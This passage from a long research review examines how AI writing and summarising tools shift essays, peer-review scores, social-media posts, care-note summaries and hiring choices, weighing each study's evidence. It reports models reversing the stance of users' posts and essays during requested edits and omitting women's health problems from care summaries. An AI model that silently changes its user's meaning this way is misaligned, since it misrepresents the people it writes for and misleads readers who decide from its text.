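Twelve of the 55 refused to have the model write any of their essay, and another 16 used it mainly for information or advice. The researchers counted these 28 as light users and the other 27 as heavy users. GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or staying neutral.

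Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than in the control group. The paper's introduction describes this relative increase as a 70% change in the essays' stance, which sounds as if most writers had switched. If the paper's significance test compares the two shares directly, they were roughly 40% in the control group and 70% among heavy users. Light users wrote essays similar in meaning to the control group's and gave similar answers about voice and creativity.

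The abstract says that extensive use "led to" the increase, but the experiment can't establish this because the researchers randomised access to the model, not how much people used it. People without a firm opinion about money and happiness have more reason to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would preserve the randomisation, but it would show a smaller effect because about half of the 55 barely used the model to write.

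Heavy users noticed some of what they had lost. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs. But they were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group was, and found writing them about as hard.

### When a grammar edit changes the argument

People might expect to lose some control over an essay when they let a chatbot write it, but probably not when they only ask for corrections. To test this kind of help, Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had received comments from an expert and then revised the essay. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

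One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. An edit for grammar reversed the first judgment by changing it to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit also removed "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The revised conclusion makes less sense than the original because its reason for waiting now favours the cars.

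To see how common such changes were, the researchers converted each draft into an embedding and measured how far revision moved it. The students' revisions moved their essays slightly, in various directions. When asked for a general revision, all three models moved the essays further and in the same direction, into a region where no student's essay had been. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards support for self-driving cars, but embeddings also reflect style, so the distance doesn't measure only changes in argument.

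According to the abstract, models significantly change a text's meaning even when asked only for grammar edits. But in that condition the models also received the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so the requests conflicted. Without the comments, the shift fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini.

The "minimal" edits have a similar problem, because the instruction was to rewrite the essay at a similar length. Someone who wants light edits is unlikely to ask for a rewrite. On a second embedding measure, and without expert comments, this instruction moved essays about five times as far as the grammar request for GPT-5 mini and nine times as far for Gemini. The verb in a request may therefore matter a great deal. Asking only for grammar corrections seems to preserve most of the meaning, but writers should still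 check the result, given the reversed conclusion.

In general revisions, the models also replaced personal anecdotes with statistics and logical arguments. They cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, whereas the students typically changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5%. These changes, along with the loss of stylistic variety described earlier, could explain why readers in the UK study thought AI-assisted writers were better informed and better educated.

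The two teams measured emotion differently, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones, while the UK readers found AI-assisted writers less angry. "Crash" or "fatal" can count as negative on a word list even in a calm sentence about road safety, whereas readers judge the tone of the whole paragraph.

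### How AI can make writing both more neutral and more extreme

The two teams' findings on opinion may differ because the models received different information. In the UK study, the model always received the writer's view, as a rating, a list of reasons or a finished paragraph. With that information, a model can write a clear case for one side and leave out the doubts that a person might include. For the essay on money, a participant could paste in the question alone, which gave the model no position to argue for. Assistants tend to answer open questions with arguments on both sides.

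The same assistant could therefore make a mild opinion sound firm and produce a balanced overview when the writer states no opinion. In both cases, the text doesn't show how strongly the writer feels. This explanation fits the designs of the two studies, but neither team tested it by giving a model the same question with and without a stated view. The studies also used different measures. In one, readers rated how extreme a writer seemed. In the other, GPT-4o sorted essays into three categories, and an essay that mentions both sides before cautiously choosing one could fit two of them.

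A text's tone can also change separately from its stance. In *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, researchers asked Llama 3.1 to improve human-written texts and scored how positive or negative the wording was. The average score fell slightly, from 13.2% to 11.4%, and the researchers report a general shift towards a more neutral tone. A more neutral tone doesn't necessarily mean a weaker position. A writer who replaces "this disgraceful policy" with "this policy fails on every count" can sound both calmer and more certain, much like the AI-assisted writers who seemed less angry but more extreme.

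*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that AI edits to social media posts can favour one side of a particular topic, but neither pattern described above predicts which side will benefit.

### Scores in peer review

Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, because scientists who review papers, unlike the essay writers, have a professional reason to care about their texts. Reviewers write an assessment of each paper and score it from 0 to 10, and these scores help decide which papers the conference accepts.

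The researchers relied on a classification by the detection company Pangram. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the company's software labelled 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated. When Pangram ran the software on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. ICLR required reviewers who used a language model to disclose it and take responsibility for its output, so Abdulhai and colleagues oversimplify the rules when they state that the conference prohibited reviewers from generating reviews with AI.

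Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had one fully human review and one fully AI-generated review. They write in the abstract that scores in the AI-generated reviews were "a full point higher" on average, but the averages in their results section are 4.43 for AI-generated reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a gap of 0.3 points. Scores go up in steps of two, so this gap is equivalent to about one in seven AI-generated reviews scoring a paper one step higher.

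Human reviews were 32% more likely than AI-generated ones to praise a paper's clarity and 58% more likely to criticise it, while AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility.

Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for the paper's quality, but not for differences between the reviewers, who decided for themselves whether to use AI. An earlier analysis of four conferences, *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, found more AI text in reviews that were submitted close to the deadline, reported low confidence, or came from reviewers who were less likely to answer the authors' replies. A rushed or unsure reviewer may give a safe middling score with or without AI, so the 0.3-point gap combines the effect of the model with the habits of the reviewers who use it.

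Two other teams have tried to isolate the effect of AI. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) compared human and AI-assisted reviews of the same papers at an earlier ICLR. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) did the same for two years of the conference, then had GPT-4o review a sample of papers by itself.

| Reviews compared with human reviews of the same papers | Conference | Difference in score |
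|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated, submitted by reviewers (Abdulhai and colleagues) | ICLR 2026 | +0.30 |
| AI-assisted (Russo Latona and colleagues) | ICLR 2024 | +0.14 |
| AI-assisted (Sharma and colleagues) | ICLR 2024 and 2025 | +0.24 for human-written papers, +0.34 for AI-assisted papers |
| GPT-4o with no reviewer involved (Sharma and colleagues) | ICLR 2025 | +1.6 for human-written papers, +2.2 for AI-assisted papers |

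The last row is the best evidence of what a model does by itself, because no reviewer chose whether to use it. GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality, so weak papers gained most. The AI-assisted reviews that people submitted were also most generous to weak papers, scoring them 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but their scores for strong papers hardly differed. People evidently corrected much of the model's leniency, or used the model only to word judgments they had already made.

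Other models can also be lenient, to different degrees. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 ICLR reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend", compared with 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by humans. A model's leniency also depends on its task. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o read the human reviews and decide whether to accept each paper, it accepted only 44 of 230, while the conference had accepted 107.

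Small differences in scores can affect decisions about borderline papers. Russo Latona and colleagues matched papers that had one AI-assisted review with similar papers that had none and whose other scores were identical. Among borderline papers, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Matching papers this way can't control for differences between their reviewers.

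In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran an experiment on reviewers' use of language models (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The organisers randomly assigned some of the papers and reviewers to one of two policies. The first banned language models. The second allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

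The policy made almost no difference to the outcome. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 under the two policies, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the senior researchers who oversaw the process rated them slightly higher in quality.

Many reviewers broke the rules, so the two groups differed less in their AI use than intended. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Pangram's software classified 52% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37% under the permissive policy, a difference of only 15 percentage points. Even if each additional AI-influenced review had scored its paper 0.3 points higher, the average score would have risen by only about 0.05.

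The experiment is good evidence that a conference can allow reviewers limited AI help without inflating its scores. It doesn't show what happens when reviewers let a model judge the paper, because both policies banned that.

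## AI-edited posts and opinion across a social network

People who read social media posts also write them, so a slant that an AI tool adds to one post can influence many later ones. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues measured how language models change the stance of posts they edit, then calculated how far opinion would move if many people on a network used such a tool.

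### How editing changes a post's stance

The source texts covered 13 contested topics. Some were tweets on topics such as feminism, atheism and Donald Trump, and others were one-sentence arguments from the web on topics such as gun control and the death penalty. Nine models, ranging from small open ones like Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, improved the tweets or turned the arguments into posts. The models had a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. The requests were ordinary, such as to make a post more engaging, and each model answered each request five times.

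The researchers scored each text by comparing its embedding with the average embedding of texts labelled as in favour and the average embedding of those labelled as against. Each score is a weighted average from five such classifiers and runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Together, the classifiers correctly classified 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments.

The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one. One tweet, in which a feminist joked that trying to make the world better apparently made them ugly, scored 0.70. Llama's rewrite, a proud declaration of support for equality, scored 0.97.

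The score measures how confident the classifiers are about which side a text takes, not how strong its opinion is. Sarcasm is hard to classify, so a plainer version of a sarcastic joke can score closer to 0 or 1 without being more extreme. But plainer writing should push opposing posts towards 0 as much as it pushes supportive ones towards 1, so it can't easily explain why posts on both sides moved in the same direction.

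Gemma 3 12B, the Google model the researchers analysed most closely, made tweets more favourable to every subject except atheism. Llama 3.1 8B and the French model Ministral produced similar results. In tweets, the Chinese model Qwen3 8B showed a significant bias only on feminism. The researchers' summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions models favoured, and atheism and the death penalty among those they pushed against.

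These results exclude edits that reversed a post's stance, because the researchers assumed users wouldn't publish them. Such reversals were common, and on most topics they went mainly in one direction.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
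| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 1.3% | 26.0% | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

Some reversals were blatant, as when Llama turned a tweet calling abortion murder into one with the hashtag "ProChoice". Others look like misunderstandings. When a climate sceptic pretended to be alarmed that ice was cracking in summer, Ministral took the alarm literally and wrote a post supporting climate action. The percentages also include classifier errors, which are most common on feminism (18% of the original tweets), but those errors would have to be extremely one-sided to produce a gap as wide as 61% against 0.4%.

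GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the nine models, reversed far fewer posts about feminism than Gemma did, and its few reversals on atheism went slightly the other way. It still had a clear lean on gun control and the death penalty.

Political sympathy does not fully explain the shifts, because Gemma moved tweets in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Another possibility is that models remove hostility when they polish a post, which would weaken the more hostile side's argument more. This would fit the results on atheism, since the atheists in the paper's examples attack Christianity while their opponents quote scripture or express faith. A model can make the religious tweets more uplifting without changing which side they support. Hostility explains the results on gun control less clearly. Comparing hostile and polite posts from the same side would test the idea.

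The researchers also asked the models to write their own statement on each topic. The opinions in these statements correlated moderately with the biases in the edits, so the opinions a model expresses when asked may also affect how it edits posts. Atheism was again the exception, since the models wrote about it favourably when asked but edited tweets to be less favourable to it. A company that checks its writing tool with a political questionnaire could therefore miss bias in the tool's edits to users' posts.

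### Why the models agree

Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the models may have similar biases because they trained on largely overlapping internet data. This is a guess, since Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't examine any training data or compare models before and after post-training.

Other studies support the claim that models have similar biases. In *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), 11 models from five countries wrote roughly 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. Each model's pattern of bias across languages and topics correlated with the average of the other ten, with a mean correlation of 0.61. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models from three companies moved student essays in the same direction.

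The evidence on the cause is mixed. Ceron and colleagues compared corpora that don't overlap, yet the political stances in those corpora correlate at 0.96 on average. Models could therefore pick up similar leanings from the web without training on the same pages.

Post-training may matter more than pretraining data for some kinds of bias. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) described invented incidents between two countries to seven base models and their post-trained versions, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The base version of Qwen 2.5 had no significant preference for or against China, but the post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region, although this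 pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.125). Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal.

American and French models mostly edit posts in similar ways, which would be surprising if post-training only moved models towards views common in their developers' countries. But developers everywhere may reward the same upbeat, polished style, and some train their models on answers written by other companies' models. These shared habits could explain the similarity just as well as shared web text does. Researchers could test this by giving base models a few examples of edited posts and having them edit the same tweets.

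### From one edit to a whole network

To estimate the effect on a network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. At each step, everyone moves to a weighted average of the opinion they started with and the opinions they see in other people's posts, which AI has edited. If everyone is equally stubborn, the rule is:

x(t+1) = λ x(0) + (1 − λ) W f(x(t))

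The function f describes the AI's edit. In its simplest form, it is:

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| x(0) | The list of everyone's starting opinions, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 for everyone |
| x(t) | The same list after t steps | To be calculated |
| λ (lambda) | Stubbornness, the weight people keep on their starting opinion | 0.2 |
| W | A table of how much each person's posts influence each other person, with weights that add up to 1 for each reader | Any |
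| f(x) | The opinion that a post expresses after AI has edited it | 0.53 at the start |
| m | The share of the writer's opinion that survives the edit | 0.9 |
| ν (nu) | The AI's neutral point, the one opinion that it leaves unchanged | 0.8 |

In this example, a single edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. Since everyone's posts now express 0.53, who reads whom (W) doesn't affect the result. Readers give 20% of the weight to their starting opinion and 80% to what they read, so their new opinion is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524.

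Their next posts start at 0.524, the AI moves them to 0.552, and opinion rises to 0.541. Opinion reaches 0.569 after five steps and 0.583 after ten, then settles at about 0.586. The total shift is 0.086, almost three times the effect of one edit.

The weights explain why the shift grows. At each step, 20% of a person's opinion comes from where they started, 72% from other people's real opinions and 8% from the AI's neutral point. The researchers compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone equally and whose opinion never changes. The 72% only passes on opinions already in the network, so the final opinion depends on the other two weights. The AI therefore accounts for 8/28, or 29%, of the final opinion, although it has only 8% of the weight at each step.

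The researchers prove a general formula for networks in which everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive. The shift in average opinion equals the average effect of one edit multiplied by (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)). With the example's values, this is 0.8 / 0.28, or 2.86. The result depends heavily on stubbornness:

| Weight on the starting opinion (λ) | Multiplier | Opinion settles at |
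|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.642 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.586 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.557 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.527 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.507 |

Once people give their starting opinion more than about 47% of the weight, the network dampens the bias instead of amplifying it. So the mathematics shows that AI edits would add up to a large change of opinion if people are easily influenced and keep using the tool.

### Simulations on real networks

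The simulations used curves fitted to Gemma's edits instead of the straight-line formula for f. The networks were real, mainly a sample of Twitter with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links, but the users' opinions were invented. In the main setting, 40% of users started with opinions around 0.75 and the rest around 0.25, stubbornness averaged 0.3, and 60% of users had AI edit every post. Each simulation ran 20 times, for 100 steps each time.

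Average opinion shifted toward Gemma's bias, and it tended to shift more on topics where the bias was larger. On abortion, the simulated population started slightly opposed and became more favourable as the share of AI users rose. The shift was largest when opinion was nearly balanced and the AI favoured the minority. Some individuals' opinions kept changing indefinitely on the Twitter network, but the average settled.

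Opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average effect of one edit, but that is the maximum across many settings, not a typical result. In the straight-line formula, the multiplier can reach 8.9 only if people give their starting opinion no more than about 10% of the weight. If they give it 30% (a stubbornness of 0.3), the multiplier can't exceed 2.3. Such a ratio can also be large when opinion shifts only modestly, if the effect of one edit is close to zero.

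Tsirtsis and colleagues say in the title of their summary that AI-powered social media "can subtly manipulate opinion at scale", but they did not measure opinion in a real population. Only the edits and the network connections are real data, and the rest follows from assumptions about how people influence one another. The researchers note that experiments have supported the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and they call for a large study on an actual platform.

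The assumptions that users accept every edit, never argue back and hear no news from outside the network all favour a large effect. The assumed level of AI use may also be too high. Even on LinkedIn, where people have professional reasons to polish their text, Pangram's software flagged 40% of long posts and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*. LinkedIn also removed its "enhance your post" tool, a leading example of the kind of feature the researchers modelled, in July 2026. Its replacement proofreads posts without changing the user's voice.

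The simulations also leave out an edit's direct influence on the writer, which would increase the effect. The simulated edits directly change only what readers see, whereas writers' own attitudes shifted in the autocomplete experiments.

### When people can choose whom they talk to

The simulated users can't unfollow anyone. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) studied the reverse situation, in which people could change groups and their opinions stayed mostly fixed. The researchers recruited 711 Americans for 80 online sessions. In each session, participants began in groups of three or four and discussed a political topic they disagreed on. After each of four three-minute rounds, they could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

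In sessions with individual assistance, GPT-4o suggested messages based only on the participant's own stance and was instructed to reinforce that stance even if it was divisive. In sessions with relational assistance, its suggestions also drew on the other members' views, and it was instructed to acknowledge their points and look for common ground. A control group had no AI.

The researchers measured segregation as the correlation between the stances of people in the same groups, where 1 would mean that people talked only to those who agreed with them. Segregation fell by 0.135 over the session with relational assistance, a significant drop compared with the control group, where it stayed about the same or rose slightly. Individual assistance didn't significantly change this measure, but it made the groups' average opinions diverge faster than without AI.

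Relational suggestions made the conversations more positive. In the control group, people's messages became less positive when the others in their group held more distant views, and relational assistance largely prevented this. Groups that exchanged many positive messages then tended to become more diverse. This link is correlational and only just significant (p = 0.043), so the explanation is less certain than the drop in segregation.

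In a later set of sessions, Huq and colleagues replaced the AI suggestions with a permanent on-screen reminder to acknowledge others and find common ground. Messages became slightly more positive, but segregation didn't fall, unlike with the AI suggestions. The reminder sessions ran in May 2026 and the others in July and August 2025, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the reminder or the AI.

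Segregation fell, but the conversations became less authentic. With relational assistance, GPT-4o wrote 37% of the messages, and across both kinds of assistance participants sent 96% of the suggestions they used unedited. Some of the goodwill that kept people together therefore came from the model. The experiment also lasted half an hour and involved strangers, who could leave a group more freely than colleagues or relatives could.

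This experiment doesn't contradict the simulations, because it measured who talks to whom, while the simulations measured the average opinion on a network. In the straight-line formula above, the shift in average opinion doesn't depend on W. A tool could bring opponents together and still move everyone's opinion in the direction of its bias.

The experiment casts doubt on whether people change their opinions as easily as the main simulations assume. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point, although many of the messages they read came from a model instructed to argue a side or seek agreement. Twelve minutes of discussion may be too short for a fair test, but the results give no sign that people put 70% of the weight on what others write, as simulated users do.

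### One guideline in Grok's instructions

Huq and colleagues got different results from the same model by changing its instructions, and a platform can change its own tools in the same way. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a real case, the "Explain this post" button on X, which asks the chatbot Grok for background on another user's post. The button helps people read posts rather than write them, but it also comes between a post's writer and its reader.

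X has published the instructions behind the button, so the researchers could recreate it. They gave Grok 4.1 Fast 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok explained each post five times, with three bullet points each time, which produced 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than 54% supported it, according to ThePrint's *AI favors gun control, legalisation of marijuana, and feminism, finds Oxford study* (2026), and 4% opposed it. The estimated gap in support was 24 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 38) in a statistical model that accounted for repeated answers about the same post.

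The instructions contain four guidelines for a good answer. When the researchers removed them one at a time, only one had a significant effect on the lean. Under that guideline, Grok should offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions.) Including this guideline widened the gap in support by 20 points (95% interval 11 to 28). Without it, Grok had no significant bias towards either side.

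This is much better evidence of a cause than the comparison of models' edits, because the researchers changed only one sentence. It also means that an imbalance in a model's output need not come from its training data. But the data still plays a part, because the guideline doesn't mention abortion, so Grok must have learned from its training which views on abortion count as mainstream. The same sentence could shift a different model's output, or Grok's output on a different topic, in another direction.

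GPT-5.4 might more readily treat one side's arguments as arguments and the other's as neutral facts. That could distort the overall gap, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gap shrank when the researchers removed a single guideline. A bigger limitation is the sample of 78 posts on one topic, all originally from 2016. The researchers also didn't test whether Grok's explanations changed any reader's mind, or whether X had intended the lean.

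### What European law covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that biases like these are legal in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested them, but it is unclear whether they must test if a model changes the stance of users' text. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The researchers doubt that a slanted edit would count as one, since the Act's examples concern content that is illegal, false or discriminatory, and an edited post can be slanted without being any of these.

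The Act has stricter rules for systems intended to influence elections or voting, but a button that polishes posts isn't intended for that. The Act requires labels on AI-generated text only when the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts such text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

A second law, the Digital Services Act, applies more directly to social networks. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks to civic discourse and elections, among other things. Slanted edits could fall under this duty if they affect public debate, but the researchers think someone would first have to prove that they do. Their simulations can't prove this because they assume that edited posts influence readers.

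This is a legal argument by academics, and a court or regulator could take a broader view of what counts as a risk to civic discourse. In the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, Sandra Wachter, the study's senior author, describes AI-mediated communication as a form of influence that "the law has yet to catch up with". The Grok audit suggests that publishing the instructions given to AI tools is one practical starting point, since the researchers could trace the lean to a single sentence only because X had published its own.

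## Decisions in hiring, social care, emergencies and public spending

Few studies have tested whether a biased writing tool changes its user's later decisions. The closest is the experiment in which autocomplete suggested praise for Jennifer and participants then recommended her salary. Studies of peer-review scores and the trust game add some evidence. In other research on AI and decisions, people read a model's summary, receive its recommendation or discuss a choice with it, then decide for themselves. They usually do not write anything, so these studies do not measure any influence that comes from composing a text.

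### Case notes that differed only in gender

Social workers record older people's needs in long free-text notes, and some services in Britain and the United States now use language models to summarise these notes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether the summaries describe men and women with identical needs in the same way.

The test used 617 real assessments from one London local authority. Rickman had Llama 3 swap the gender in each, turning "Mrs Smith" into "Mr Smith", and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. Rickman also excluded assessments that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, because swapping the pronouns would have changed the situation. Four models then summarised both versions at six length limits, so each model produced 3,702 summaries about women and 3,702 about men.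 Nobody told the models to treat the sexes differently, so any consistent difference is a learned bias.

Gemma, an open Google model from 2024, showed the largest differences.

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Uses about women | Uses about men |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| Despite | 753 | 478 |
| Unable | 276 | 373 |
| Complex | 105 | 167 |
| Disabled | 1 | 18 |

"Text" tops the list because Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. Some pairs of summaries differed in ways that could matter to a care manager. Gemma wrote that one man had been in hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but for the matching woman it mentioned only "subsequent health complications". It described another man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility",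 and the woman with the same notes as "independent and able to maintain her personal care".

These examples differ much more than the average pair. "Complex" appeared about 4.5 times per 100 summaries of men and 2.8 per 100 summaries of women. Across all summaries, Gemma used only 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms for men than for women. Some of the significance tests also treat every word as a separate observation, although Gemma summarised each assessment six times. But the pattern doesn't seem to be due to chance, since Rickman found it again in about 400 synthetic case notes.

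Gemma mostly left out women's problems rather than inventing problems for men. Rickman checked the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a term appeared in a summary but not in the original notes. Omissions are harder to catch than inventions because nothing in the summary looks wrong.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a commentary from September 2026, concludes that the bias came from one model's training choices and that choosing a model is therefore a clinical decision. The difference between Llama 3 and Gemma supports this, although nobody has compared their training data. The commentary is less reliable on the details. It says Gemma recast women's physical problems as emotional ones, but Gemma used mental-health terms more often for men. BART, a Meta model from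 2019, was the one that used "emotional" more often for women (33 times, against 6 for men). Rickman also cites a study of Wikipedia-based summaries in which Llama 3 was the more biased model, so a good result on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

Rickman didn't measure care decisions. Councils award care according to need, so a summary that plays down a woman's illnesses could delay or reduce her care. A social worker who visits her would probably correct some of that impression, though Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect a visit to correct all of it. Researchers could test the effect on decisions by giving care managers one summary from each pair and asking how many hours of help the person should receive.

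### Summaries that made products more appealing

The closest evidence on how slanted summaries affect decisions comes from shopping. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa and colleagues (2025) found that models' summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26% of cases. They then had 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*

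This bias was learned, since the researchers didn't tell the models to flatter the products. But they picked summaries that changed a review in extreme ways, such as from negative to positive, so the 32-point gap doesn't apply to summaries in general. If the other 74% of summaries had no effect, the average rise would be about 8 points at most, and summaries that made a review more negative would lower it further. Participants also said only what they would buy, and headsets and radios are not high-stakes purchases.

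Readers may depend less on a summary if they also see the original. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people considered buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. They saw the seller's description, then either an AI summary or customer reviews, then the other. After each stage they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers biased the AI summaries by rewriting Amazon's, for example by changing "fast" autofocus to "slow".

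Both the summaries and the reviews moved people's ratings, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews. Summaries had much more influence when people saw them before the reviews, whereas reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more.

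If the same is true of case notes, a care manager who reads the full notes first would be partly protected. But services adopt summaries so that staff don't have to read the full notes.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on one of several public debates, with or without an AI summary that emphasised benefits or harms. The summaries shifted people's attitudes, their support for policies and what they said they intended to do. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than the middle strengthened the effect on attitudes, but not on policy support or intentions.

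### Choosing three candidates out of five

In one survey, 80% of organisations that use AI to screen job applications said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). This review protects applicants from the AI's bias only if reviewers notice and correct it.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 Americans recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The researchers had checked that these four résumés were similarly strong. The fifth candidate was unqualified and served as an attention check. Résumés signalled race through names and memberships, such as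 membership of an Asian student association.

Participants first chose candidates without AI, then with three sets of recommendations that differed in racial balance. The researchers set these recommendations themselves instead of having a model produce them during the experiment, so the bias was induced, and the AI neither wrote nor summarised anything. However, they based the moderate level on a learned bias, measured by how often three open language models ranked white candidates' résumés highest for the same jobs.

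The table shows how often the recommendations favoured white candidates and how often participants chose two white candidates and one other.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Favour white candidates as often as real models did | 74% | 75% | 76% | 70% |
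| Favour the other candidates equally often | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Other candidates only | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People's choices closely followed the AI's in both directions. The University of Washington quotes lead author Kyra Wilson as saying, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." But people mostly followed even the most obvious bias, choosing white candidates 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates.

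Despite the 90% figure, many of the other candidates still got interviews, because anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to include at least one from each group. The gaps between equally qualified people were still large. Without AI, every qualified candidate for a high-status job had about a 75% chance of an interview. With the moderate bias, the chance rose to 88% for a white candidate and fell to 62% for the others. With the severe bias, the chances were 95% and 55%.

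The résumés' similar quality also made the AI's recommendation easy to follow. A participant who can't separate four similar résumés loses nothing by using the recommendation as a tie-breaker, and might override it if it favoured a clearly weaker candidate. Real shortlists often include similarly qualified candidates, so the result matters, but it doesn't show that recruiters would pass over the best applicant. The researchers excluded the 15% of trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, and professional recruiters would probably read more carefully.

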